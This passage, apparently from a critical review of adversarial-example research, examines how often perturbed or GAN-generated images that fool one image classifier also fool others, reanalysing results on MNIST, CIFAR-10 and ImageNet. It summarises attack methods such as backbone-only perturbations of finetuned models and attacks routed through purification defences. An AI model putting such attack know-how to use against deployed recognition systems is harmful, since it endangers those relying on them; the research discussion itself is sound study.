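This explains why size mattered so much in the earlier experiments. The smallest successful perturbation stops just beyond the source classifier's boundary and may not reach the target's. In the same Euclidean units, Szegedy's smallest perturbations were about 1.7 long, and the enlarged ones 2.8. The networks were different, so these lengths match Tramèr's distances only approximately, but the jump from 5.9% to 43% is about what one would expect if the enlarged perturbations crossed a second boundary shortly beyond the first.

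Some shared failures don't require a source classifier. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the images of 3s and the images of 7s, then moved each digit a distance of 4 towards the other class's average. People could still read the digits, though some had a faint "ghost" of the other digit.

| Classifier (3s against 7s) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
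| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

The perturbation depends only on the data, and it fooled all four classifiers some of the time. Tramèr's group showed that any linear or quadratic classifier that is accurate on these digits must also be vulnerable to it.

### Two classifiers that don't share their failures

Tramèr and colleagues built a counterexample to the natural assumption that the same images will fool two classifiers if both are accurate and easy to fool.

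The researchers started with a linear and a quadratic classifier to tell 3s from 7s. Both were over 98% accurate, and more than 60% of perturbations of length 4 transferred between them. The researchers then added an artificial mark to every image by changing two pixels near the centre, allowing negative values. The two pixels have opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7.

If the two values are $a$ and $b$, each either 1 or −1, the possible marks are:

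| Digit | $(a, b)$ | Product $ab$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | (1, −1) or (−1, 1) | −1 |
| 7 | (1, 1) or (−1, −1) | 1 |

A linear classifier can use the mark only through a sum $w_1 a + w_2 b$. If both versions of each mark are equally common, this sum averages zero for both 3s and 7s, whatever the weights. So the linear classifier gains nothing from the mark and still relies on the digit's shape. A quadratic classifier can multiply two pixels, and the product $ab$ identifies the digit perfectly.

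The two classifiers now have different weaknesses. An ordinary gradient perturbation alters the shape enough to fool the linear classifier, but it doesn't change the sign of $ab$, so the quadratic classifier is still correct. Reversing the sign of one central pixel reverses the sign of $ab$ and fools the quadratic classifier, but barely changes the linear classifier's output. (Reversing both pixels would leave $ab$ unchanged.) An attacker has to combine the two perturbations to fool both classifiers.

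The mark is artificial, and the example doesn't show how often anything like it occurs in real photographs, but it does disprove the general claim. Both classifiers were trained on the same images with the same labels, and both were easy to fool, yet their adversarial examples didn't transfer. Transfer depends on whether the classifiers rely on the same features of the image.

### Training on mislabelled images

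Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that real classifiers usually do rely on the same features, including some that people can't see. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. For two classes with labels $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0,$$

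which means that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if it remains useful when an attacker chooses the worst permitted perturbation $\delta$ for each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A useful feature that fails the second test is fragile. It helps classify ordinary images, but a small perturbation can make it indicate the wrong label. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor a robust feature, such as the shape of an ear, over a fragile one that predicts the label equally well.

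To show that fragile features really do predict the class, they built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled:

1. Take a training image, for example of a dog, and choose another class, for example "cat".
2. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinary classifier answers "cat". People still see a dog.
3. Label the perturbed image "cat" and add it to the new training set.
4. Train a new classifier on these images only.
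5. Test it on ordinary, unperturbed images with correct labels.

The new classifier had good accuracy on the ordinary test images. Training on perturbed images of dogs labelled "cat" had helped it recognise real cats. It could not have learned this from the visible shapes, so the perturbations must have contained features that real cats also have.

In one version the new label was random, and in another it followed a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog "cat". The second version is a harder test, because a classifier that learned to associate the shape of a dog with "cat" would get real dogs wrong. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, and the new classifiers again recognised ordinary test images well above chance.

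If two classifiers learn the same fragile features, a perturbation that changes those features should fool both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training several network designs on the mislabelled images. The designs that learned more from these images, as measured by accuracy on the ordinary test set, were also more likely to be fooled by adversarial examples made for the original network. This is a correlation across a small number of designs, so a more general similarity to the original network could explain both results. It is still better evidence than a high transfer rate alone, because the new classifiers' accuracy shows that they learned features from the perturbations.

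Not every adversarial example works this way. Crawford and colleagues made CIFAR-10 images that fool one network but not others with the same design and different random starting points. A network trained on these images with the wrong labels did not learn to classify ordinary images. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, only 3.9% of the images made to fool one network still received the chosen wrong label, and 85.7% went back to their original label. Ordinary adversarial examples kept the wrong label 95.1% of the time.

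Crawford and colleagues call the delicate images "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one set of weights. Bugs were common among the smallest successful perturbations, and shared features became more important as the perturbations grew. Crawford's group expects many examples to lie between these two kinds. The bugs are consistent with the hole that Liu's group found in VGG-16, and they give a second reason why small perturbations transfer poorly. Some perturbations stop short of the target's boundary, and others exploit a fault that the target doesn't have.

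### Attacks on inputs and on internal representations

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proves that two networks can fail on exactly the same inputs and still respond differently when an attacker alters the numbers inside them.

Suppose a network first turns an image $x$ into an internal representation $\phi(x)$, a list of $H$ numbers, and then computes its score with a list of weights $w$:

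$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x).$$

A second network stores the same information in a different form. For an invertible matrix $Q$, let

$$\tilde{\phi}(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde{w} = Q^{\top} w.$$

The two changes cancel, so the second network computes exactly the same score:

$$\tilde{w}\cdot\tilde{\phi}(x) = w^{\top} Q\, Q^{-1}\phi(x) = w\cdot\phi(x).$$

This is true for every input, including a perturbed photograph or a digit generated by a GAN, so any image that fools one network also fools the other.

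An attacker could instead leave the image alone and add a perturbation $\delta$ to the internal representation. The first network's score then changes by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot Q\delta$, which are usually different. For example, the first network might store two numbers $(a, b)$ and use $a$ as its score. The second stores them as $(b, a)$ and uses the second entry, so its score is also $a$. Adding 1 to the first entry raises the first network's score by 1 but doesn't change the second's.

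For a fixed length, the perturbation that changes the first network's score most points along $w$. The transfer ratio $R$ is the change it causes in the second network's score, divided by the change in the first's:

$$R = \frac{w\cdot Qw}{\|w\|^2} = \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. This is a ratio of changes in scores, unlike the transfer rate, which counts mistakes.

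If $Q$ is a random rotation or reflection, $Qw$ points in a random direction. $R$ then behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. It is positive half the time and negative half the time, so its average is zero. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\,|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}.$$

The last internal representation of a ResNet-18, a small version of the ResNet, has 512 numbers, so $H = 512$ and the formula gives $\sqrt{2/(512\pi)} \approx 0.035$. A perturbation that changes the first network's score by 10 would typically change the second's by about 0.35, and in the wrong direction half the time. The average size of $R$ shrinks fairly slowly as $H$ grows, but large values quickly become very unlikely. At $H = 512$, the probability that $R$ is above 0.2 or below −0.2 is less than one in 10,000.

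Gupta and colleagues then trained ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seeds, each about 95% accurate. For each attack, they took 20 images from one class and searched for a single perturbation that would make a network assign all 20 to another chosen class. They optimized some perturbations on one network and others on three, five or seven networks together, then tested them on networks left out of the search.

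Input perturbations worked about as well on the new networks as on the original ones, or slightly less well. Perturbations of the internal representations worked on the networks they were made for but had little or no effect on the others. However, perturbations of the first layer sometimes transferred, possibly because the networks' representations had not yet diverged much.

The input attacks were targeted, and they transferred much better than the 0–4% that Liu's group found for targeted attacks built on a single network. But the test was easier, because it used one network design and ten classes instead of 1,000. The perturbations may also have been very large, with max-norm bounds from 0.25 to 1. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, the smallest bound is about eight times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, and the largest would let an attack replace the picture entirely. A network that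 then chose the target class might be right. The contrast between inputs and internal representations is therefore more convincing than the high transfer on inputs.

The proof also assumes that both networks compute the same function, which is the assumption that matters most for real classifiers. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks can differ by more than a rotation. Two classifiers that are each 95% accurate must agree on at least 90% of the test images, but their accuracy doesn't limit how much they disagree on other images.

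### Why GAN-made images are attacks on inputs

Song's search adjusts a latent code, and Dunn's 2020 method adjusts BigGAN's activations. Both change values in the generator, not the classifier. The result is an ordinary image, and an attacker can give the same image to any classifier. Both methods therefore attack a classifier's inputs rather than its internal representations, so Gupta's argument against transfer doesn't apply to them.

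The older explanations apply less directly to generated images. Tramèr's group measured boundaries close to real digits, and Ilyas's group studied small changes to real photographs. A generated digit can lie far from every training image, where the training data does less to make two classifiers learn the same boundary. It may also fool a classifier through its visible shape rather than a fragile feature. An odd but legible 7 could mislead many classifiers because their training sets contained few like it, much as some unaltered photographs mislead many classifiers.

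## GAN-made images tried on classifiers they were not made for

If an odd but legible 7 misleads classifiers in general, digits that a GAN makes to fool one network should also fool others. Song's, Dunn's and Wang's groups all tested this, mostly on MNIST. Their transfer rates vary widely, and low rates are much more common than high ones. Some of the high rates probably have little to do with classifiers failing on the same inputs.

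### Song's images on five other networks

Song and colleagues started from the 9,000 images they had made for Madry's adversarially trained MNIST network. They kept the roughly 7,700 that most judges gave the intended label and ran them through five other networks. They had originally searched for images that Madry's network would put in a chosen wrong class, but in this test they counted any wrong answer as an error. The table gives each network's accuracy on these images and the drop, in percentage points, from its accuracy on real digits.

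| Target classifier | Real digits | GAN images | Drop | GAN images with noise | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry's architecture, ordinary training | 99.5% | 95.1% | 4.4 | 78.3% | 21.2 |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.3% | 92.7% | 6.6 | 73.8% | 25.5 |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 99.4% | 93.7% | 5.7 | 84.9% | 14.5 |
| Raghunathan's certified network | 95.8% | 77.1% | 18.7 | 78.1% | 17.7 |
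| Wong and Kolter's certified network | 98.2% | 84.3% | 13.9 | 63.0% | 35.2 |

Each drop is the transfer rate minus the target's ordinary error. In the first row, for example, the transfer rate without noise is 4.9% and the ordinary error is 0.5%, so the drop is 4.4 percentage points.

The first row is the most surprising. The target has the same architecture as the source and lacks only the adversarial training, yet it classifies 95.1% of the images correctly, though all of them fool the source. Sharing an architecture evidently does little to make the images transfer. Sharing adversarial training doesn't seem to do much either, since the adversarially trained ResNet loses only 5.7 points. Most of these images must depend on something peculiar to Madry's trained network.

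The two certified networks lose more accuracy, but their drops should be measured against their accuracy on fresh images from the same GAN, not on real digits. Song's group didn't measure this for any target. Raghunathan's network is the least accurate of the five on real digits, and it may just be worse at unfamiliar ones. The small drops could also shrink further if fresh GAN images were the baseline.

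### What the noise adds

When the search can also add noise of up to 0.3 of the brightness range, the average drop in accuracy across the five targets rises from 9.9 points to 22.8. The largest of the ten drops is the 35.2% reduction in a certified classifier's accuracy that the paper's introduction mentions. That result is for Wong and Kolter's network with noise, and the network loses 13.9 points without it.

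For the two networks with ordinary training, about three quarters of the drop appears only when the search can add noise. For the adversarially trained ResNet and Wong and Kolter's network, the figure is about 60%. The GAN could account for even less than the remainder, because a search that can add noise has less need to change the latent code, so its digits may be closer to the GAN's ordinary output than those in the first version.

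The noise is also large enough that it could fool Wong and Kolter's network by itself, since ordinary PGD needed a bound of only 0.2 to fool that network most of the time. But that PGD noise was made for Wong and Kolter's network, while this noise was made for Madry's, so the comparison is inconclusive. There is no run with the same kind of noise on real digits, and none with random noise of the same size.

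Raghunathan's network is an exception. Its accuracy is one point higher with the noise than without, so noise made for Madry's network apparently doesn't make the images more likely to fool this one. PGD noise of about the same size usually does fool Raghunathan's network when it is made for that network. Song and colleagues conclude that noise "generally" improves transfer, which is true for four of the five targets, but this supports the older finding about large perturbations more than any claim about GAN-made images.

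### Dunn's six classifiers

Dunn and colleagues ran a larger transfer test covering every ordered pair of their six MNIST classifiers. One is Wong and Kolter's network and one has no defence. The other four come from *MixTrain* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2018), which applied a faster method of certified training to a small and a large convolutional network, each for two max-norm bounds.

| MixTrain model | Hidden units | Trained for a bound of | Accuracy on real digits |
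|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,804 | 0.1 | 99.5% |
| B | 4,804 | 0.3 | 94.0% |
| C | 28,064 | 0.1 | 99.5% |
| D | 28,064 | 0.3 | 96.6% |

The next table gives the percentage of each source's roughly 20,000 images that each target also got wrong, judged by the intended label.

| Made for | Wong and Kolter | A | B | C | D | Undefended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and Kolter | – | 20.2 | 18.4 | 9.0 | 60.7 | 16.8 |
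| A | 19.5 | – | 14.1 | 13.3 | 55.2 | 4.7 |
| B | 5.2 | 4.8 | – | 1.6 | 57.8 | 2.6 |
| C | 25.8 | 47.6 | 13.9 | – | 67.8 | 12.1 |
| D | 5.9 | 7.3 | 9.4 | 4.3 | – | 1.7 |
| Undefended | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 48.0 | – |

Transfer rates average 57.9% into model D and 10.7% across the other 25 pairs of models. The average for the whole table, 18.6%, is not typical of either group.

### Is model D fooled, or just bad at generated digits?

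D's ordinary errors can't explain the high transfer rates in its column. D misclassifies 3.4% of real digits, less than B's 6.0%, yet transfer into B averages only 11.7%.

A better explanation is that D fails on this GAN's digits whether or not the GAN has been finetuned to fool a classifier. Dunn's group doesn't report D's error rate on images from the GAN before finetuning, which would test this directly. The closest substitute is the bottom row of the table, where the GAN was finetuned against an undefended network. Such a network is easy to fool, so the generator probably doesn't have to move far from ordinary digits. Wong and Kolter's network and models A to C get between 1.3% and 2.7% of those images wrong, but D gets 48.0% wrong.

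If we treat that row as each target's baseline and subtract it from the rest of the column, D no longer stands out. An average of 12.4 points is left for D, compared with 11.5 for Wong and Kolter's network and models A to C together.

The images made for D support the same conclusion. If D already mislabels about half of the GAN's ordinary output, a generator barely has to change to fool it, and other classifiers should label most of the resulting images correctly. Those images transfer at only 5.7% on average. If D's 57.9% came from failures typical of MNIST classifiers, we'd expect images that exploit those failures to transfer more often.

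The baseline is only a substitute for a proper control, because the images in the bottom row did fool one network. It is also unclear why D would have this problem when C, which is the same size, and B, which has the same training bound, do not. Even so, I would not count D's column as evidence of shared failures until someone runs the control.

### Why transfer can run one way

Images made for model C fool model A 47.6% of the time, while images made for A fool C only 13.3% of the time. Similarity between the two models is the same in both directions, so it can't fully explain this difference. Another possible reason is that A fails on more images. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 unusual digits, A gets 300 wrong and C gets 84 wrong, including 40 that both get wrong. 40 of C's 84 failures (47.6%) also fool A, but only 40 of A's 300 (13.3%) also fool C.

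The real networks partly match this example. A and C are equally accurate on real digits, but A makes 1.7 to 3 times as many mistakes as C on images made for each of the other four classifiers. The example is a simplification, because each generator produces its own images and the two rates don't come from one common set.

Transfer also depends on which classifier the images were made for. Leaving out D as a target, images made for Wong and Kolter's network, A or C transfer at 18% on average, compared with 4% for images made for B, D or the undefended network. The first three are all certified for a bound of 0.1 and accurate on real digits. Fooling them may take stranger digits, which then fool other classifiers too. Perturbations showed a similar pattern, as the smallest successful changes transferred poorly and larger ones transferred much better.

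### Digits that may have changed class

A stranger-looking image may also show a different digit from the one intended. If errors are counted against the intended label, a target classifier that labels such an image correctly is recorded as sharing the source classifier's failure. Song's transfer test avoids this problem because people had checked the images, but nobody checked Dunn's 20,000 images per source classifier.

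In a separate check, people saw the intended digit in 90% of the images that fooled an undefended network and in 80% of those that fooled Wong and Kolter's network. The other 20% is about as large as the transfer rates from Wong and Kolter's network to A, B and the undefended network. On those numbers alone, images that no longer looked like the intended digit could account for nearly all of that transfer.

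The table gives a tighter limit on the share of images that clearly show a digit other than the intended one. An accurate classifier should disagree with the intended label on all such images, so their share should be roughly no higher than the lowest rate in the row. For images made for Wong and Kolter's network, the lowest rate is 9.0%, from model C. Many of the images that people rejected were therefore probably ambiguous rather than good drawings of another digit. Images that clearly show another digit could still explain up to about half of the transfer to A, B and the undefended network.

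A misclassifies 47.6% of the images made for C. The undefended network gives the intended label for 87.9% of the same images, so on at least 35.5% of them it gives the intended label and A does not. Unless the undefended network is wrong about many of those, most of A's errors are on images that do show the intended digit.

### AT-GAN's images

In the AT-GAN paper, Wang and colleagues compared several attacks on one pair of architectures per dataset. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they made images for Model A and tried them on Model C, which has more convolutional filters. (These are not the MixTrain models with the same letters.) For CelebA, they made images for a plain convolutional network and tried them on a VGG. The table gives the error rates of the second model in each pair.

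| Target | Real images | PGD | Song's search | AT-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 1.0% | 97.5% | 23.8% | 65.3% |
| MNIST, trained on PGD | 1.0% | 4.1% | 20.1% | 17.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary training | 7.8% | 84.7% | 39.2% | 58.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, trained on PGD | 10.0% | 14.6% | 30.3% | 15.2% |
| CelebA, ordinary training | 2.1% | 18.3% | 9.6% | 63.7% |
| CelebA, trained on PGD | 2.4% | 4.1% | 38.8% | 17.6% |

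AT-GAN's images transfer well to classifiers with ordinary training. On MNIST, the error rate on these images is 64.3 percentage points above ordinary error. Training the target classifier on PGD perturbations removes most of this excess, leaving only 5.2 points on Fashion-MNIST. PGD attacks weaken similarly against such classifiers. AT-GAN penalises its generator for moving away from the original image, so the generator may partly learn a kind of perturbation, which adversarial training can counter.

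Song's search, by contrast, has nearly the same rate on MNIST however the target was trained, between 20.1% and 23.8% across the four kinds of training that Wang's group tried. The images could be exploiting a weakness that adversarial training doesn't fix. It's also possible that about a fifth of them no longer show the intended digit, which can't be ruled out because Wang's group reports no human labels.

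Song's figures make the second explanation fairly plausible. The three uncertified targets were wrong on 4.9% to 7.3% of the checked images. The check had rejected 14.8% of the images that fooled Madry's network, because a majority did not give them the intended label. If a target disagreed with the intended label on all of the rejected images and on 4.9% to 7.3% of the rest, it would disagree on 19.0% to 21.0% overall, which is close to what Wang's group found. The match may be partly coincidence, because the source networks differ and Dunn's results suggest that targets disagree with the label on only some of the rejected images.

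Wang and colleagues offer a related reason why AT-GAN's images don't always transfer best: less realistic images could transfer more. But they didn't have human judges rate realism, and AT-GAN's own images may also be unrealistic.

### Does the auxiliary classifier filter out transferable images?

In another objection to Song's method, Khoshpasand Foumani (2020) argues in a master's thesis, *On the Evaluation of Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Networks*, that the method considers only images that fool the attacked classifier but not the auxiliary one, and so misses a large part of what an attacker could use. Khoshpasand Foumani compares the decision boundaries of an auxiliary classifier with those of ordinary convolutional networks and finds them similar, which counts against Song's hypothesis that the auxiliary classifier is relatively uncorrelated with the one under attack. Khoshpasand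 Foumani instead trains a separate GAN for each class, with no auxiliary classifier, and reports that the resulting images transfer, based on 100 images with the intended label 6.

The objection doesn't explain the low rates in Song's transfer table, because the weight on the auxiliary classifier was zero in every MNIST run. Wang's group also used zero when it ran Song's search on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. It used 100 on CelebA, where the search reached 38.8% against the PGD-trained target, more than twice AT-GAN's rate. If the auxiliary term removed most of the transferable images, we would expect a much lower figure.

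### How much transfer is "moderate"?

Song's and Wang's groups both describe their results as "moderate transferability", and Song's group adds that the images could threaten classifiers the attacker can't inspect. That claim is reasonable for an attacker with many attempts, even at the lowest rate in Song's table. If each image has an independent 4.9% chance of fooling the target, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 60 images will fool it. For 60 ordinary test digits, at an error rate of 0.5%, the chance of at least one error is 26%.

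"Moderate" somewhat overstates how much the classifiers share failures on the noise-free images. Three of the five classifiers Song tested still label more than 92% of these images correctly. Accuracy drops more on the other two, but there is no baseline for their accuracy on generated digits.

Dunn and colleagues instead suggest, from the wide spread of their results, that transfer may depend more on the networks than on how the images were generated. Model D's column and the gap between A and C both show how much the choice of networks matters. But Dunn's test used only one way of generating images, so it doesn't show how much the method matters in comparison. Wang's test allows methods to be compared because it keeps the pair of architectures fixed. On CelebA, AT-GAN's rate is more than six times that of Song's search when the target has ordinary training, but less than half of it when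 the target has trained on PGD perturbations.

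## Target classifiers trained or built differently from the source

Dunn's results suggest that transfer depends heavily on the pair of networks, but six MNIST networks are too few to show which differences between networks matter. The larger comparisons all use perturbation attacks, so their results may not carry over to images that a GAN makes from scratch.

### Why large perturbations overstate transfer

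In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang and colleagues (not the AT-GAN group) tested ordinary and adversarially trained versions of four ImageNet architectures. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B are convolutional, while ViT-B and Swin-B are transformers, which process an image as a set of patches.

Transfer tests often limit perturbations to a max norm of 16/255. Within that limit, PGD perturbations made for the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the other three ordinary classifiers 6.2% of the time on average, while those made for the adversarially trained Swin-B fooled the four ordinary classifiers 78.5% of the time.

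Wang's group argues that a large perturbation can damage a picture's content, causing many classifiers to get it wrong even if they share no particular weakness. Size alone can't explain the 78.5%, because the ResNet-50 perturbations had the same bound and little effect. A more likely reason is that fooling an adversarially trained network requires changing visible shapes, and a bound of 16/255 is large enough to allow this.

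The group's main test therefore uses a bound of 4/255 and only images that every classifier first gets right. As a second check, it runs targeted attacks at 16/255, since general damage is unlikely to produce one chosen wrong class. It also adjusts for how hard the target is to fool:

$$\text{normalised rate} = \frac{\text{transfer rate}}{\text{success rate of the same attack made directly on the target}}.$$

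An attacker with full access to the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B succeeds on only 14.2% of images, so a transfer rate of 2.2% is about 15% of the direct attack's success rate.

### Training matters more than architecture

The table shows how often PGD with a bound of 4/255 fooled the adversarially trained ResNet-50.

| Source classifier | Target fooled |
|---|---|
| The target itself (direct attack) | 32.2% |
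| ViT-B, adversarial training | 7.4% |
| Swin-B, adversarial training | 7.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B, adversarial training | 6.8% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 0.4% |

The ordinary ResNet-50 has the same architecture as the target, yet its perturbations almost never transfer. Perturbations from three different architectures transfer much more often, apparently because those networks, like the target, were adversarially trained.

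The transfer rate averaged 5.8% across all twelve pairs of adversarially trained classifiers. Perturbations made for the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the other ordinary classifiers 2.8% of the time. After normalising, the average for the twelve pairs rises to about 18%, while the rate for the ordinary classifiers stays near 3% if direct PGD attacks fool them nearly every time, as they do the ordinary ResNet-50.

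The claim that adversarially trained classifiers share more of their failures therefore rests largely on the normalised rate. The direction of the perturbation clearly matters, because perturbations of the same size from the ordinary ResNet-50 succeeded on only 0.4% of images. This counts against the objection that the few images on which an adversarially trained classifier can fail are borderline cases that any perturbation might make it misclassify.

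Wang and colleagues also argue that this transfer comes from shared weaknesses rather than clever attack design, because OPS, an attack built to transfer, did no better than plain PGD (5.9%). I find this less convincing because OPS fooled its own sources much less often than PGD did and still transferred equally well. With the bound at 16/255, OPS transferred better, at 48.5% against 37.2%.

### Maps of sensitive pixels

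To see whether classifiers are sensitive in the same places, Wang's group draws a map for each classifier and image. Each colour value of each pixel gets a 1 if the gradient of the loss is above 0.00001, a −1 if it is below −0.00001, and a 0 otherwise. The similarity of two maps $L_1$ and $L_2$ is their cosine,

$$\frac{L_1 \cdot L_2}{\|L_1\|\,\|L_2\|}.$$

For example, the four-entry maps (1, −1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, −1) each have two sensitive entries and agree on one of them, so their similarity is 0.5. If two classifiers' signs were unrelated, agreements and disagreements would cancel, so the similarity would be about 0.

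Averaged over 100 images, the similarity was close to zero between two ordinary classifiers and between an ordinary classifier and an adversarially trained one. It was positive for every pair of adversarially trained classifiers, whose sensitive pixels cluster on the object. Djilani and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared the gradients themselves on 1,000 images. The near-zero similarity between ordinary classifiers also fits Liu's finding that their gradients are almost at right angles to each other.

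### Purification defences

A purifier is meant to remove a perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. Simple purifiers blur the image or compress it as a JPEG. Diffusion purifiers add noise, then use a diffusion model to remove both the noise and, ideally, the perturbation.

Wang's group put eight purifiers in front of the same ordinary ResNet-50. The attacker had full access to that classifier and to a ninth purifier, a fast diffusion method called DDIM. Because purification is random, the attack averaged its gradients over five runs. The table gives the percentage of images misclassified with five of the eight purifiers under three versions of the attack, all with a bound of 4/255.

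| Purifier on the target | Attack on the classifier alone | Attack through DDIM | Attack through a mean filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter (blurring) | 31.4 | 94.2 | 100.0 |
| JPEG | 19.4 | 82.2 | 35.8 |
| DiffPure (diffusion) | 6.0 | 63.6 | 7.4 |
| ContrastDiff (diffusion) | 5.0 | 58.0 | 8.8 |
| SSNI (diffusion) | 6.2 | 91.2 | 13.2 |

The attack through DDIM had an average success rate of 80.4% across the undefended classifier and the eight purifiers, and 79.5% across the purifiers alone. The purifiers caused errors on 2% to 13% of the images without any attack, which accounts for only a small part of the attack's success rate.

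This is by far the highest average transfer in the study with a bound of 4/255, but it isn't comparable with the 5.8% between adversarially trained classifiers, because only the purifier changed here rather than the whole classifier. The attacker already knew how to fool the ResNet-50 and only had to get the perturbation past the purifier. Wang and colleagues reply that a shared classifier doesn't make transfer inevitable, and the last column supports them, since attacks through a mean filter rarely get past DiffPure. But they didn't put a different classifier behind the purifiers, so we don't know how much of the 80% would remain if they had.

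The maps add little here. Many purifiers have no usable gradient, so the group adds random noise to the image and records how the purified output responds. A value gets a 0 if it barely changes, a −1 if it always shifts in the same direction regardless of the noise's sign, and a 1 otherwise. All pairs of purifiers had positive similarity, but these numbers label types of response, not opposite directions, so the similarity between unrelated maps doesn't average to zero. If two purifiers each assigned −1 to a random 80% of values and 1 to the rest, they would agree on 68% and disagree on 32%, for a chance similarity of 0.36.

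### Adversarially trained classifiers as sources

In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) compared ordinary and adversarially trained sources on a larger scale. From 36 architectures, they chose four small ones as sources and eight larger ones as targets, each trained both ways. They perturbed 2,000 ImageNet photographs by at most 16/255. The table gives the targets' average accuracy. I calculated the clean averages from the results for individual targets.

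| | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Perturbed for ordinary sources | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Perturbed for adversarially trained sources | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Adversarially trained sources produced more transferable perturbations for both kinds of target. Awad and colleagues stress the 13.2% accuracy when source and target both had adversarial training, and infer that such networks share a vulnerability. But those targets were less accurate to begin with. Perturbations from adversarially trained sources lowered their accuracy by 51 percentage points, about the same as the 52-point drop for ordinary targets. The source's training made a larger difference, since perturbations from ordinary sources lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained targets by only 16 points.

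An ordinary source worked better than an adversarially trained one in only 5 of the 32 pairs with ordinary targets, including some pairs of closely related networks. Perturbations made for an ordinary DenseNet121 reduced the accuracy of an ordinary DenseNet201 to 8.5%, compared with 12.0% for those made for the adversarially trained DenseNet121. Perturbations also transferred better from the ordinary source when it was EfficientNet-B0 and the target was EfficientNet-B7, and when it was ViT-Tiny and the target was ViT-Base. Two similar ordinary networks may learn the same fine textures, which less similar networks don't use.

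Djilani and colleagues got a different result for ordinary targets when perturbations were limited to 4/255. Switching to adversarially trained sources raised the success rate against adversarially trained targets by 6.4 points on average, but lowered it by 35 points against an ordinary ResNet-50. Two differences between the studies could explain this. An attack limited to 4/255 often fails even on an adversarially trained source, so it has less to transfer, whereas 16/255 is enough to fool that source. Also, most of Djilani's attacks used a WideResNet as the source, which is closely related to the ResNet-50 target, and Awad's ordinary sources did best against closely related targets.

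Two classifiers can also be related because they began as the same network. Many developers download a backbone, a network that someone else has trained on a large image collection, and finetune it for their own task. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) finetuned 352 classifiers from 21 families of backbones and compared about 20,000 pairs of classifiers that shared a backbone. Their simplest attack uses only the public backbone and requires no information about the finetuned classifier's task. It perturbs a photograph to make the backbone's internal representation as different as possible from the original's. This worked better than a strong attack that queries the target, and nearly as well as attacks with full access to it, so finetuning evidently leaves much of the backbone's weakness in place.

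### Classifiers with hand-designed features

In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) tested whether classifiers that don't learn their own features are harder to fool. They used histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), a method that divides an image into cells and measures how strongly edges run in each direction. They perturbed CIFAR-10 photographs to fool VGG-16, a neural network, and gave the HOG features of the altered images to four older kinds of classifier and a small neural network.

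The one-step attack from the panda example, with a bound of 4/255, reduced accuracy by between 16.6% and 59.1% of its starting value, depending on the classifier and the HOG settings. The same images reduced the accuracy of AlexNet, another neural network, by 14.4%. Hsain's group concludes that HOG features provide no inherent protection.

The large drops are hard to interpret because the classifiers had trained on the unaltered versions of the same photographs. The table compares their accuracy on those photographs and on unseen ones, for one of the eight HOG settings.

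| Classifier | Unseen photographs | Training photographs | Training photographs, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 26.9% | 54.3% | 30.4% |
| Decision tree | 23.4% | 35.2% | 20.8% |
| Linear support vector machine | 41.3% | 42.0% | 27.4% |
| Kernel support vector machine | 33.4% | 74.3% | 31.0% |

The kernel support vector machine's accuracy falls from 74.3% to 31.0%, but its accuracy on unseen photographs is only 33.4%. It had memorised many of its training images, and the perturbation may do little more than stop them matching what it memorised. The linear support vector machine had memorised almost nothing, so its fall from 42.0% to 27.4% is better evidence of transfer. But random noise of the same size would also add false edges, and Hsain's group reports no comparison with it.

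The one-step attack lowered accuracy more than PGD in all 32 combinations of the four older classifiers and eight HOG settings. Hsain and colleagues suggest that PGD's many steps fit the attack to details of VGG-16 that HOG discards. AlexNet's accuracy was also lower after the one-step attack (77%) than after PGD (83%), so the effect isn't specific to hand-designed features. Hsain and colleagues acknowledge that they used one dataset and one source network and didn't repeat the runs with different random seeds. The experiment makes it doubtful that hand-designed features stop transfer, but it doesn't establish how much transfer occurs.

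### An average rate and a single image

An attacker with only one attempt needs to know whether a particular image will fool a particular classifier. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, give the example of someone trying to get past an airport's face-recognition system, for whom even an 80% chance of success is too low. They argue that without access to the target's parameters, nobody can predict whether a particular image will fool it.

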